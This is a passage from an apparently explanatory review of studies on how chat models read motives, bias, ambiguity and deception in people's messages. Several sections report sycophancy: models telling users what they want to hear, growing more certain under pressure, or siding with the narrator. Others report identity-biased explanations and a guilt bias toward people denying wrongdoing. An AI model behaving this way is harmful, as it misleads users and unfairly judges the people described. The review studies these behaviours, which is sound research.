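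*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used this asymmetry to test models for the fundamental attribution error. The test was one of 30 that the paper ran on 20 models, all released in 2024. Each item describes a controversial action by a manager. The model is the manager in one version and an observer in the other. Both versions offer the same two explanations, one about the manager's character and one about the situation, and the model rates its preference between them on a seven-point scale. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The score is high if the model blames the situation when it is the manager and character when it is the observer.

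GPT-4o scored 0.18 on average. Answering 4 in one role and 5 in the other would give 0.2, so this is a small effect. The score is also much lower than its scores for anchoring on an irrelevant number (0.60) or for crediting itself for its successes and blaming circumstances for its failures (0.59). Malberg and colleagues note that GPT-4o also generated the test items, which may have given it an advantage.

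The score has a more basic problem as a measure of the fundamental attribution error, because it measures consistency between two roles. A model that blamed character every time in both roles would score zero, as would one that always blamed the situation, although Ross would have considered the first a severe case of the error. A positive score could mean that the model is too harsh as an observer, too lenient as an actor, or both, since no item has a known correct explanation. The test also relies on an asymmetry between actors and observers that Malle had already found to be weak in people. A model has no actions of its own to excuse in these stories, so its answers as the "actor" may reflect how people in such stories usually defend themselves.

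### Who gets the credit and the blame

Comparing explanations for different people avoids some of these difficulties, because if only a name and nationality change, the explanation normally shouldn't. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave models short accounts of a success or failure, such as winning a national maths competition, and asked them to choose among four causes. Effort and ability are internal causes, while the difficulty of the task and luck are external ones. They calculated

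d = [P(effort) + P(ability)] − [P(difficulty) + P(luck)]

where each P is the probability the model gives to that answer. A model that gives effort 40%, ability 30%, difficulty 20% and luck 10% has a d of 0.4, which means that it leans towards internal causes. That is favourable to someone who succeeded and unfavourable to someone who failed.

The benchmark has about 140,000 prompts and covers six racial groups, six religions and 15 nationalities, with male and female names for each. The three main models were Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, where the number is the model's size in billions of parameters. Their explanations varied with identity, but the direction depended on the model and the setting:

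- **Race.** When a prompt described a single person, White and Black men received mostly external explanations. When two people had the same success, Qwen tended to credit that of East Asian people to causes such as luck.
- **Religion.** In prompts about two people, Qwen and Llama explained the successes of Sikhs and Buddhists more favourably, while Aya was kinder about the failures of Christians and Jews.
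- **Nationality.** The models often blamed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people on internal causes.

Raj and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the models favour dominant groups and marginalise minorities. The models also blamed French and German people for their failures, and the researchers note that the harsher explanations of White people's failures run counter to real power relations. After correction for the number of tests, 78% to 89% of the results for individuals remained significant. However, the researchers were testing whether d differed from zero, so a model that leaned towards internal causes equally for everyone could pass every test.

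The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain the differences. When the researchers changed "a German" to "who is German", and did the same for other nationalities, the share of Llama's answers that stayed the same was usually about 88% to 97%. Adding a second person who had also failed made more difference, and all three models became more likely to give internal causes for the failure.

Raj and colleagues compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller models explained outcomes more by luck and difficulty, while the largest relied more on effort and ability. The smallest model gave more external explanations for failure than for success. The largest did the reverse, so it was more inclined to blame people for failing and less inclined to credit them for succeeding. The trend was similar for race, religion and nationality. However, it rests on only three models,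 and they come from different Llama releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so size may not be the only cause. The trend also may not hold for the much more capable models that people use now.

The study shows that some models explain identical events differently for different groups. If they do the same with messages, they might read a curt email as rude or rushed depending on the sender's name. The study doesn't show that the models blame people too much, because the prompts give little beyond an outcome, and nobody can say whether effort or luck was the real cause. Effort also isn't a lasting trait, so a model that attributes a failure to too little work has blamed the person but hasn't necessarily judged their character.

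### How strongly models react to a description

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared models with 1,000 people on five decisions that involve trust: how to rate a senior manager, how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone's non-profit, how long to travel with a guide and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions made the person seem high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and varied the person's age, gender and religion. The models included GPT-5 and versions of Gemini 2.5, which are newer than any in the other two studies, although OpenAI and Google have since released successors.

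Models and people mostly responded in the same direction, but models responded more strongly. On average, models scored a manager described as highly competent 3.58 points higher than one described as less competent, while people scored the more competent manager 1.57 points higher. For integrity, the differences were 3.22 and 1.28 points. GPT-5's decisions about how long to leave a babysitter with the children had a 0.83 correlation with the sitter's competence, compared with 0.48 for people's decisions. In the manager scenario, though, trust was about as closely related to competence for people (0.68) as for GPT-5 (0.64).

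Lerman and Dover describe the models as more extreme and more consistent than people. They acknowledge that some of the consistency comes from the study's design. Each human answer came from a different person with their own habits and experiences, while each model answered the same kind of question many times. One person answering repeatedly might also give fairly uniform answers. There were on average about 1,700 runs for each model and scenario, but only about 200 people per scenario.

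People's demographic biases were weaker and less consistent than the models', though the same difference in numbers makes bias harder to detect in people. The models' biases were sometimes large. In the loan scenario, most models recommended about $5,000 more for a man than for a woman, and being Jewish added between $2,000 and $14,000, depending on the model. The models showed little demographic bias in the manager, guide and babysitter scenarios.

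In one respect, the models drew narrower conclusions about character than people did. People who thought someone was competent also tended to think them kind and honest, a pattern psychologists call the halo effect. The models' judgments of these three qualities were less closely linked. The halo effect is a common way to read too much into limited evidence, because it extends one good or bad impression to the whole person.

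These experiments start with a description of someone's character, so they don't test whether a model would infer that character from a single act. They do suggest that what a user says about someone will strongly influence a model's judgement. Stronger reactions aren't necessarily worse, because the descriptions were the only evidence and nobody knew how much trust each person deserved. But a user's account of a difficult colleague is less reliable than an experimenter's description, and a model that gives them the same weight will be overconfident.

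### How far the human evidence applies

Malberg and colleagues argue that models are likely to acquire human biases because they learn from human writing and developers refine them with human feedback. That is a good reason to look for the fundamental attribution error in models, but the causes psychologists propose for it don't all apply equally well to them. Like a human stranger, a model often lacks information about the author's circumstances, and it may also have learned people's mistaken beliefs about how others behave under pressure. It's less clear why a model would stop at a first impression the way a tired or distracted person does.

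The Castro experiment suggests a more direct test than these three studies provide. Researchers could collect messages from people who wrote under different kinds of pressure and also reported what they really thought. They could then show a model each message with and without a description of the circumstances, and check whether its estimates of the writers' views changed as much as the writers' reports justified. The messages would have to be new, because a model's training data may include discussions of the Castro essays and the answer psychologists consider right.

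Until someone runs such a test on current models, the claim that chatbots blame character too readily when they interpret messages is an extrapolation from people. Researchers have measured other biases in models, such as unequal explanations for different groups and strong reactions to descriptions of character. Those biases matter in themselves, but a model could have both without making the fundamental attribution error.

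## What do chat models answer when asked what someone meant?

When a user asks what someone meant, a chatbot can list the possibilities, choose one of them, or say little about the message and advise the user how to reply. The wording of the question can push it towards choosing one. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who had asked ChatGPT what a partner "probably meant" by a text, and then "is he upset with me?" The first question calls for a best guess and the second for a yes or no.

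Two studies from 2026 tested how models handle ambiguous behaviour, and their results seem at first to disagree. Yuan and colleagues found that chatbots nearly always settled on one explanation, while Fong and colleagues found that models' first answers were almost entirely tentative.

### Closure in 72 answers

Yuan and colleagues study interpretive closure, settling on one explanation of an ambiguous situation when the evidence doesn't justify it. They wrote 24 prompts based on situations the first author had encountered, six each about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships. In March 2025, they collected 72 answers by giving each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus, and Gemini Flash. Their standing instruction to the models described the situation as ambiguous and asked for a natural, conversational reply.

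An answer counted as preserving uncertainty only if it acknowledged that the matter was unresolved, didn't settle on a single interpretation, and gave no advice that assumed one. Yuan and colleagues judged that 9 of the 72 answers (12.5%) met this standard. The other 63 treated the matter as settled in one or more of four ways.

In 20 answers (28%), the model agreed with the user's view of events and expanded it into a fuller story. Half of these answers were about early romance. One user described a woman who had laughed at everything he said all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. Gemini answered that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".

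Nine answers (12.5%) replaced the user's reading with a different one that was just as definite. When a student worried that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude replied that the student was "probably reading too much into it" and offered another explanation as "what might really be going on".

Advice that assumed a particular reading was far more common, appearing in 63 answers (87.5%). One prompt asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding the subject. Gemini leaned towards one explanation, then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" to "remove the ambiguity". All 24 of Gemini's answers contained this kind of advice, as did 23 of GPT-4o's and 16 of Claude's.

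Sixty-three answers also used hedges such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still centred on one favoured interpretation. Claude did this most often, in 22 of its 24 answers.

The examples show how strict the standard was. Raising the debt gently is sensible whether the friend has forgotten it or is avoiding it, and the friend's response would be new evidence. The user who asked about the evening out gave two facts that suggested different readings, but didn't propose a reading for Gemini to align with. Another coder might have classified both answers differently. We can't tell how often coders would disagree, because the first author did all the coding and the study reports no measure of agreement with anyone else.

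The published counts are also inconsistent. If Claude hedged around a single reading in 22 answers, GPT-4o gave presumptuous advice in 23 and Gemini did so in 24, at least 69 answers showed some form of closure. That leaves at most three that preserved uncertainty, but the headline figure is nine. Nine is also the number of answers without presumptuous advice (eight from Claude and one from GPT-4o), so the headline figure may reflect only that measure. Either way, most answers showed closure under this standard. But Yuan and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and don't offer 12.5% as an estimate of how chatbots behave in general. Developers have also since replaced all three models.

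### Who tells the story

Half of the prompts were in the first person and half described somebody else's situation. The models aligned with the narrator in 13 of 36 answers to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 answers to third-person ones. Reversals were less common for first-person prompts (3) than for third-person ones (6). Advice and hedging hardly differed between the two.

The whole gap in alignment came from two of the four subjects. For teachers and students, 4 of 9 first-person answers aligned and no third-person answers did. For friendships, the figures were 3 of 9 and none. In the romance and workplace prompts together, third-person answers aligned slightly more often, at 7 of 18 against 6 of 18 for first-person answers. Yuan and colleagues wonder whether power plays a part, so that models support an affected speaker but excuse a higher-status person when an outsider tells the story.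 They don't claim to have shown this, and it would not explain the gap for friendships, which involve no such hierarchy.

Even if all 72 answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 13 against 7 about one time in five. But three models answered each prompt, so the answers weren't independent. The first-person and third-person prompts also ended with different questions. One first-person prompt about a cold supervisor ends "Am I overthinking this?", while a third-person prompt about a distant teacher ends "What might be going on?" The first question invites reassurance and the second invites a list of possible explanations, regardless of who is telling the story.

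Other researchers have found that some models respond differently to first-person and third-person prompts. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), seven models gave in to an opinion more often when the user stated it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to someone else, by 13.6% on average. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared models' assessments of emotional situations described in the first and third person. A few models assessed the third-person version of a distressing situation as less unpleasant and less unfair, but most models' assessments changed little.

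*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts whose top-ranked comment said the poster was. Each model judged the same conflict twice, once as posted and once in a neutral third-person version. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. An average above 0.5 means the model went easier on people who told their own story.

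GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they showed no such leniency. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, averaged 0.56. But the balance was easy to change. When Isley and colleagues told Claude and Gemini to engage more receptively with the user's perspective, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

Isley and colleagues measured blame, which is only indirectly related to motive. A model could find the user equally at fault in both versions and still describe the other person as spiteful in one and tired in the other. An answer can also be partial in what it leaves out. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a flattering model mentions the other person less often. But the present evidence does not justify assuming that current chatbots side with whoever is typing.

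### Four questions about the same event

Fong and colleagues' test, MentalLoom, is much larger, with 604 first-person accounts of ambiguous behaviour, most of them 25 to 50 words long. In one, a friend called Sarah hears the narrator's news, says "You should be proud of that achievement" in a flat voice and turns back to her drink. Language models wrote the accounts, following instructions to include a small mismatch between the behaviour and some other cue so that both a friendly and an unfriendly reading would fit. Another model then selected the usable ones, using criteria developed by two psychologists.

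Eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, received every account. None came from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Each model saw every account in three versions: on its own, after a statement describing symptoms of depression, and after one describing symptoms of social anxiety. Each version continued for four turns, for a total of about 58,000 answers.

In the first turn, the user asks for a numbered list of as many plausible explanations of the other person's behaviour as the model can think of. In each later turn, the user asks what the model thinks explains the behaviour and says that a few sentences are enough. The user also describes how they feel, which adds no evidence about the event. They say in the second turn that they keep replaying the interaction, in the third that they still feel unsettled, and in the fourth that they need a clear answer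 before they can stop thinking about it.

The model that had selected the accounts then labelled each explanation for certainty, as merely possible, preferred, or highly certain. It also recorded whether the explanation implied a favourable, neutral or unfavourable attitude to the user. On a sample of answers, its labels agreed well with the psychologists' (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Fong and colleagues combined the two labels into a measure they call certainty-weighted interpretive valence:

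score = average over explanations of (v × c)

Here v is 1 for a favourable attitude, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an unfavourable one. The weight c is 1/3 for a possible explanation, 2/3 for a preferred one and 1 for a highly certain one. Suppose a model answers that Sarah was probably proud of the narrator, but may have been tired or may have resented them. The three explanations contribute 2/3, 0 and −1/3, and the score is their average, 1/9 or about 11%.

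A high score requires an answer that is both kind and certain, so the score doesn't measure confidence alone. An answer that Sarah was certainly tired would score 0, and an answer that she certainly despised the narrator would score −100%. The table shows the eight models' average scores when the user disclosed no symptoms.

| Turn | Request | Possible | Preferred | Highly certain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
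| 1 | List plausible explanations | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% | +3.8% |
| 2 | What do you think explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% | +16.4% |
| 3 | Same question, still unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% | +9.7% |
| 4 | Same question, needs a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% | +17.7% |

The score rose from 3.8% to 17.7% over the conversation, but 12.6 of those 13.9 percentage points came between the first and second turns, when the request changed from a list to an opinion. Certainty also increased most then. The scoring rules made some of this inevitable, because they counted "She was distracted" as possible within a list of possibilities but as highly certain on its own.

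After the second turn, asking again didn't raise the average certainty of the answers. More of the explanations were merely possible in the fourth turn than in the second, and the share that were highly certain ended almost exactly where it had started. Much of the increase in certainty from the first answers to the last therefore came from the change of question. The score dropped temporarily in the third turn, partly because unfavourable readings doubled from 6% to 12% of explanations when the user said they still felt unsettled.

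Individual models differed widely around these averages. From the first turn to the last, the share of explanations that were highly certain rose from 2.5% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% for Nemotron 3 Super, but fell for the other six models. Even right after being told that the user needed a clear answer, Llama 3.3 70B presented 92% of its explanations only as possibilities.

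To isolate the effect of the conversation, Fong and colleagues gave models the same account and the same fourth request, either with or without the three earlier turns in between. The answers that followed the full conversation were more certain, more favourable about the other person's attitude and more emotionally supportive. Fong and colleagues suggest that models treat repeated requests as dissatisfaction with uncertainty. Another possibility is that models leave out alternatives they have already listed when the user wants only a few sentences. If so, the user loses less, because the earlier list is still in view.

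In Anthropic's study of people seeking guidance from Claude, users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Some criticised Claude's first assessment and others supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. It was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations, according to a passage from the study quoted in Willison (2026). These conversations are harder to judge than MentalLoom's, where new facts could not explain a change in the answer, because the extra detail users supply can be real evidence.

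### Bad days and good intentions

Two results from MentalLoom look contradictory. In the first turn, without any disclosure, 30% of explanations were negative and 18% positive. But when Fong and colleagues looked only at the attitude to the user, 10% were unfavourable and 18% favourable, with nearly all the rest neutral.

The first label marks an explanation as negative if it includes anything unpleasant, even the other person's own troubles. "She was stressed but wanted to help you" counts as a negative explanation with a favourable attitude to the user. So a model can often suggest stress or bad news while rarely suggesting that the person dislikes the user. This pattern is the opposite of hostile attribution bias, and it gives little support to the idea that models are quick to blame people's character. It doesn't show that the models were right, because the episodes are invented and there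 are no true motives to check the answers against.

Disclosing symptoms strengthened both tendencies at first. After a disclosure of depression, negative explanations rose from 30% to 39%, and favourable attitudes rose from 18% to 21%. After a disclosure of social anxiety, negative explanations rose only to 34%, while favourable attitudes rose by about the same amount as for depression. The gap in favourable attitudes widened over the conversation. By the last turn, 45% of explanations given to users with social anxiety implied a favourable attitude, compared with 37% for users who had disclosed nothing. The certainty-weighted scores were 23.4% and 17.7%, respectively.

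A shift that large is hard to justify from the evidence. The user's anxiety has little bearing on why Sarah spoke in a flat voice. An anxious user may have heard coldness that wasn't there, which would justify a somewhat kinder reading, but the answer should then include a warning that the account may be unreliable. The shift more likely came from a tendency to reassure the user. About two-thirds of answers in the last turn acknowledged the user's feelings, while almost none did in the first turn unless the user had disclosed symptoms.

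### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The models tested in MentalLoom gave tentative answers when the user asked for a list, but they favoured one explanation much more often when the user also asked for an opinion. Yuan and colleagues asked their chatbots questions that call for a conclusion, such as "What does that tell you?" The form of the question therefore accounts for much of the conflict between the two studies.

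Scoring explains more of the difference between the two studies. MentalLoom's rules place "I would lean towards time pressure" at the middle level of certainty. Yuan and colleagues quote Gemini's similar phrase, "I'd lean more toward", when they class its answer about the unpaid debt as closure, meaning a failure to preserve uncertainty. MentalLoom also ignored advice unless it contained an explanation, while in Yuan and colleagues' study advice was one of the two most common ways chatbots reached closure. An answer that listed four possible motives and then recommended an apology could therefore count as tentative in MentalLoom and as closed in Yuan and colleagues' study.

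Some doubt remains because the studies used different models. MentalLoom's second turn also changed more than the form of the question. It added the user's distress and a limit of a few sentences, which leaves less room for alternatives. A direct test would present the same situations to the same current models, request possibilities once and an opinion once, and score the explanations and the advice together.

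Neither study measured calibration, and closure in Yuan and colleagues' sense isn't the same as overconfidence. A situation can support several readings without supporting them equally. In the office example from the first section, 95 of the 115 people who wrote "Fine. Do what you want." meant nothing hostile. Telling the recipient "He's probably not angry with you" would therefore be well calibrated, yet it would still count as closure because the reply is built around a single reading. Whether "probably" is too strong in a given case depends on how often such readings are true, and invented situations provide no data on that.

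### Should a model choose one reading?

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that choosing one reading of an ambiguous term can do harm even when that reading is reasonable. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what it means. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books containing "sex acts". A plain yes or no hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case under that rule.

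People routinely settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so any tendency to pick one meaning affects an enormous number of questions. Users may take a model's polished answer as final, whereas they would treat a friend's opinion as something to think about. And chatbots, unlike courts and similar institutions, don't have to give reasons or allow appeals. The second reason is a claim about how people behave, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues qualify with "perhaps".

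They list nine risks. Some concern the person asking, who may stop deliberating, lose practice at interpretation, or hand authority over meaning to the company that built the model. Others concern the answer, which may leave out reasonable alternatives or present the model's values as neutral fact. The rest build up across society. One interpretation may become the default, different models may converge on the same reading, groups may stop sharing a vocabulary, and people may become less able to tolerate uncertainty. Much of the support comes from research in other settings, such as findings that students who use language models put in less effort and reason less well.

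Most of their cases concern contested words rather than motives. No further fact would settle what "qualified" means in a job advertisement. But the colleague who wrote "Fine. Do what you want." did have some motive, even if nobody else can check it, so a reading of his message can be wrong, and it makes sense to give that reading a probability. Some questions involve both a motive and a contested word. Whether a partner was "gaslighting" someone depends on what he was trying to do and on what the word covers. A chatbot that answers yes has taken a position on both, and the user may notice only the judgment about his motive.

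The risk of losing alternatives applies most directly to motives. Someone who is told only that a friend is avoiding them may never consider that the friend is short of money. The risk to shared understanding also arises when both people in a personal quarrel describe it to a chatbot and each comes away with a convincing account that the other wouldn't recognise.

Still, an answer often has to choose one reading to be useful, as Gur-Arieh et al. accept. Someone who must reply to the colleague before lunch can send only one reply. The Reddit user who asked what a partner "probably meant" had already allowed for uncertainty and wanted to know which reading was most likely.

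Refusing to rank the possibilities can also mislead. Yuan and colleagues recommend that assistants present several interpretations without prematurely ranking them. If a chatbot tells the recipient of the office message that it could be hostile or harmless, the recipient might take this to mean 50% each. Over the 115 identical messages, that estimate has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A flat statement that the message isn't hostile scores 0.17, and the calibrated estimate of 17% scores 0.14. The unranked answer is the least accurate of the three, although it sounds the most careful. In an office where half of such messages were hostile, the 50% estimate would be exactly right, and the flat denial would score 0.50. How firmly a model should choose therefore depends on how strongly the evidence favors one interpretation, which a rule of always keeping every reading open doesn't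 take into account.

A model can also give its best guess along with the alternatives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest controls that let a user switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". They also describe a content moderation system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and passes it to a person.

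Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to answer an ambiguous request with a list of interpretations and a separate answer for each. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and for leaving out spurious alternatives when it was clear. The second reward matters for messages too, because a chatbot that finds hidden meanings in "See you at six" is no better calibrated than one that finds only one meaning in every message.

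Saparina and Lapata tested the method on answering questions in conversation and on translating requests into formal queries, where people can list the valid answers in advance. People could also list plausible motives for a colleague's message, but they would need to know how often each one is the reason for those words before a model could learn how much weight to give it.

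## Can a model tell from text alone that a writer is lying?

Deceit is easier to test than most motives, because researchers can ask people what they believe and then have them argue the opposite. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) count a text as deceptive if its author doesn't believe what it asserts, even if the assertion is true. One participant correctly wrote that camels store fat in their humps but believed that the humps hold water, so the text was deceptive. Another participant's false claim that the humps hold water was honest because the participant believed it.

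Suppose a colleague writes that a client has postponed a deadline. He may have misread the client's email, in which case he is wrong but honest. Or he may believe that the deadline hasn't changed and be making up an excuse for late work, unaware that the client really has postponed it. Anyone who judged his honesty by checking with the client would be wrong in both cases. A false claim can still be evidence of a lie, but only if the writer was in a position to know better.

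### How well people do

In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people told lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that their participants were correct 50% to 53% of the time. The participants also showed a truth bias, which is a tendency to judge more messages honest than really are, while lie bias is the opposite. Researchers usually measure both biases by the share of messages that a judge calls honest, which should be 50% for an unbiased judge if half of the messages are lies. The participants called 59% to 64% of messages honest.

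Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This habit works well in daily life, where most messages are honest, but badly in an experiment where half of them are lies. According to the theory, the best way to catch a liar is through evidence or a confession, which the reader of a short text usually doesn't have.

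### Arguments their authors didn't believe

Velutharambath and colleagues built DEFABEL, a collection of texts, to test whether deception can be detected from wording alone. They began with 30 factual questions on which people disagree, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. In the first version, German speakers wrote a persuasive argument for a statement the researchers had chosen, then reported whether they believed it. Of the 1,031 texts, 643 contradicted the author's reported belief.

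This design can miss lies because people who argue for a view may talk themselves into it before they report what they believe. In the second version, each participant therefore first chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, confirmed the choice and explained it. They then wrote two arguments, one for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive. The texts averaged just under four sentences, about the length of a short email.

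Psychologists have proposed many signs of lying in writing. They expect liars to write shorter, simpler texts because lying takes effort. Liars may also avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie, and their invented stories should contain fewer sensory or checkable details. Velutharambath and colleagues measured dozens of such features and found no statistically significant correlation with deceit in any version of the DEFABEL dataset. Each version has roughly 800 to 1,000 texts, which is enough to reveal a strong cue but perhaps not a faint one.

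They also examined four older English collections, where some cues were statistically significant. But the correlations were small, and their direction sometimes changed between collections. Language that a word-counting program scored as "authentic" correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with lying in a collection of short factual statements and in one of personal plans.

Some supposed signs of lying also depend on who is writing. Research reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues found that liars use "I" less in individualistic cultures but more in collectivist ones. People writing in a second language may give simple accounts with few details even when they are telling the truth. A detector that treats simplicity as a sign of lying would flag them more often than it flags native speakers.

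Velutharambath and colleagues then tested several kinds of classifier, scoring each by the average of its F1 for deceptive texts and its F1 for honest ones. Random guessing scores about 0.5. A language model they had trained for the task scored almost 0.8 on an older collection of opinions about subjects such as euthanasia. Most classifiers stayed close to 0.5 on DEFABEL, and on its first German version, every trained classifier did worse than random guessing when the texts covered new topics.

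Chat models did no better. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini called most DEFABEL texts honest, even though the researchers told them in the prompt that an author could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. More detailed instructions and worked examples raised the best scores, but only to 0.53 to 0.57.

When prompted to reason step by step, the smaller models became more inclined to judge texts deceptive (lie bias), Mistral most of all. One such prompt scored 0.73, but largely because the model called everything deceptive. In the larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, this lie bias mostly disappeared, and the tendency to judge texts truthful (truth bias) returned with every type of prompt. Their overall scores were not substantially better. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results show only that size alone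 didn't help in that generation. Later training may have changed this.

Mistral's explanations for its mistakes often concerned factual accuracy. For example, it judged that the participant who privately believed camels' humps are filled with water was not lying, because the writer was "stating accurate information". A model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its verdict, but here they match the pattern of errors.

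Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that the cues disappeared because liars and debaters use the same techniques to persuade. Another possibility is that the participants were only following instructions, like the students who wrote assigned essays about Castro. They asserted things they didn't believe, but they hadn't decided to deceive anyone and risked nothing if a reader noticed. People who lie on their own initiative may write differently, and the researchers accept that their findings may not extend to lies with higher stakes.

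The older opinion collection complicates both explanations, because its participants were also told to argue against their own views, and classifiers could still tell the texts apart. But those participants wrote about moral questions and did not have to be persuasive. Either difference might explain the clues they left.

### Which way models lean

Markowitz and Hancock found a much stronger truth bias in early chat models than in people. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard called 67% to 99% of messages honest, depending on the model and the prompt. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reports that these models together caught about 1% of lies when the question was neutral and 45% when the prompt said half the texts were lies.

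Barkett and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight newer models, using three prompts and 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake. In the main comparison, models trained to reason before answering came closer to the true half, calling 59% of the reviews honest, compared with 71% for the others. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Its reasoning model, R1, called 79% honest, while V3, which doesn't reason first, called 55%.

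OpenAI's o3 had the best result. It was right 74.5% of the time with one prompt and did about equally well on genuine and fake reviews. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 98% of the genuine reviews but only 16% of the fake ones. Barkett and colleagues interpret this kind of imbalance as sycophancy, though their prompts expressed no opinion for a model to agree with.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same reviews differently depending on the prompt's wording. When asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, it labeled 66.5% of the reviews honest. When the prompt began with a warning that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", it labeled only 29% honest, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. The warning added no evidence that would justify the change.

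What people are talking about can also reverse a model's bias. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran twelve studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. It was most accurate (57.7%) when they described their feelings about friends, and it called 71.7% of those statements honest. But when students denied cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

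Higley's *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (2025) describes a study in which the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It labeled about four in five honest people as liars, nearly the same rate as for actual liars. In the preprint of their study, Markowitz and Levine call this a "strong guilt bias" when people deny wrongdoing. The study used recordings rather than texts, but chatbot users may well paste in denials too, such as a partner's message insisting that nothing happened.

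People had judged one set of interviews correctly more than 70% of the time. The model did worse than chance on the same interviews, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. Accuracy can fall this low because most people in a realistic sample are honest, so a judge who accuses nearly everyone of lying will usually be wrong.

### Giving models a theory to consult

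A model might detect lies better if it were given what researchers have learned about lying. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), Markowitz and Levine tested this with seven theories of deception. They collected the main publications on each theory and built a system that found the six most relevant passages before each judgement. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 reviews, statements and interview transcripts with and without the passages, for a total of 39,200 judgements.

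Adding passages from the literature made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The instructions stated the theory's core principles in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that theory is useless.

The choice of theory changed the models' bias far more than their accuracy. With truth-default theory, they called 88% of the texts honest. With the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details others could check, they called only 32% honest. (Levine developed truth-default theory, but took no part in building the systems or analysing the results.)

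None of the seven theories did better than calling every text honest. By the published counts, 416 of the 700 texts were honest, so that rule would have been right 59.4% of the time. The best theory reached 58.8%.

Accuracy can be misleading when honest and deceptive texts are unequal in number. In one set of 112 interviews, 94 students honestly denied cheating and 18 lied. Without the extra passages, models instructed in truth-default theory were right 74% of the time, and models instructed in the verifiability approach were right 32% of the time. Yet under neither approach could the models tell liars from honest students. They accused 17% of the liars and 15% of the honest students under truth-default theory, and 75% and 76% under the verifiability approach. Accuracy was lower under the verifiability approach almost entirely because the models accused more students, most of whom were honest.

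Across all the texts, again without the passages, the models called 44% of the lies and 38% of the honest statements deceptive. They were only about 1.16 times as likely to accuse a writer who was lying as one who was honest. By Bayes' rule, an accusation should raise a 50% suspicion of lying to about 54%. A model with this record could be calibrated only if its verdicts barely changed its confidence.

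Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models on average, and also the most inclined to call texts honest. Most of the texts were honest, so this tendency may partly explain its accuracy. The study did not include the strongest models now available, which might find more evidence in the texts.

### What an accusation is worth

If lies were rare, even a much better detector would usually be wrong when it flagged a message as a lie. Suppose a detector catches 70% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of honest messages. In a test where half the messages are lies, it is right 75% of the time. That is close to the 74.4% average accuracy that *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports for 3,653 text classifiers, after adjusting for unequal numbers of lies and truths.

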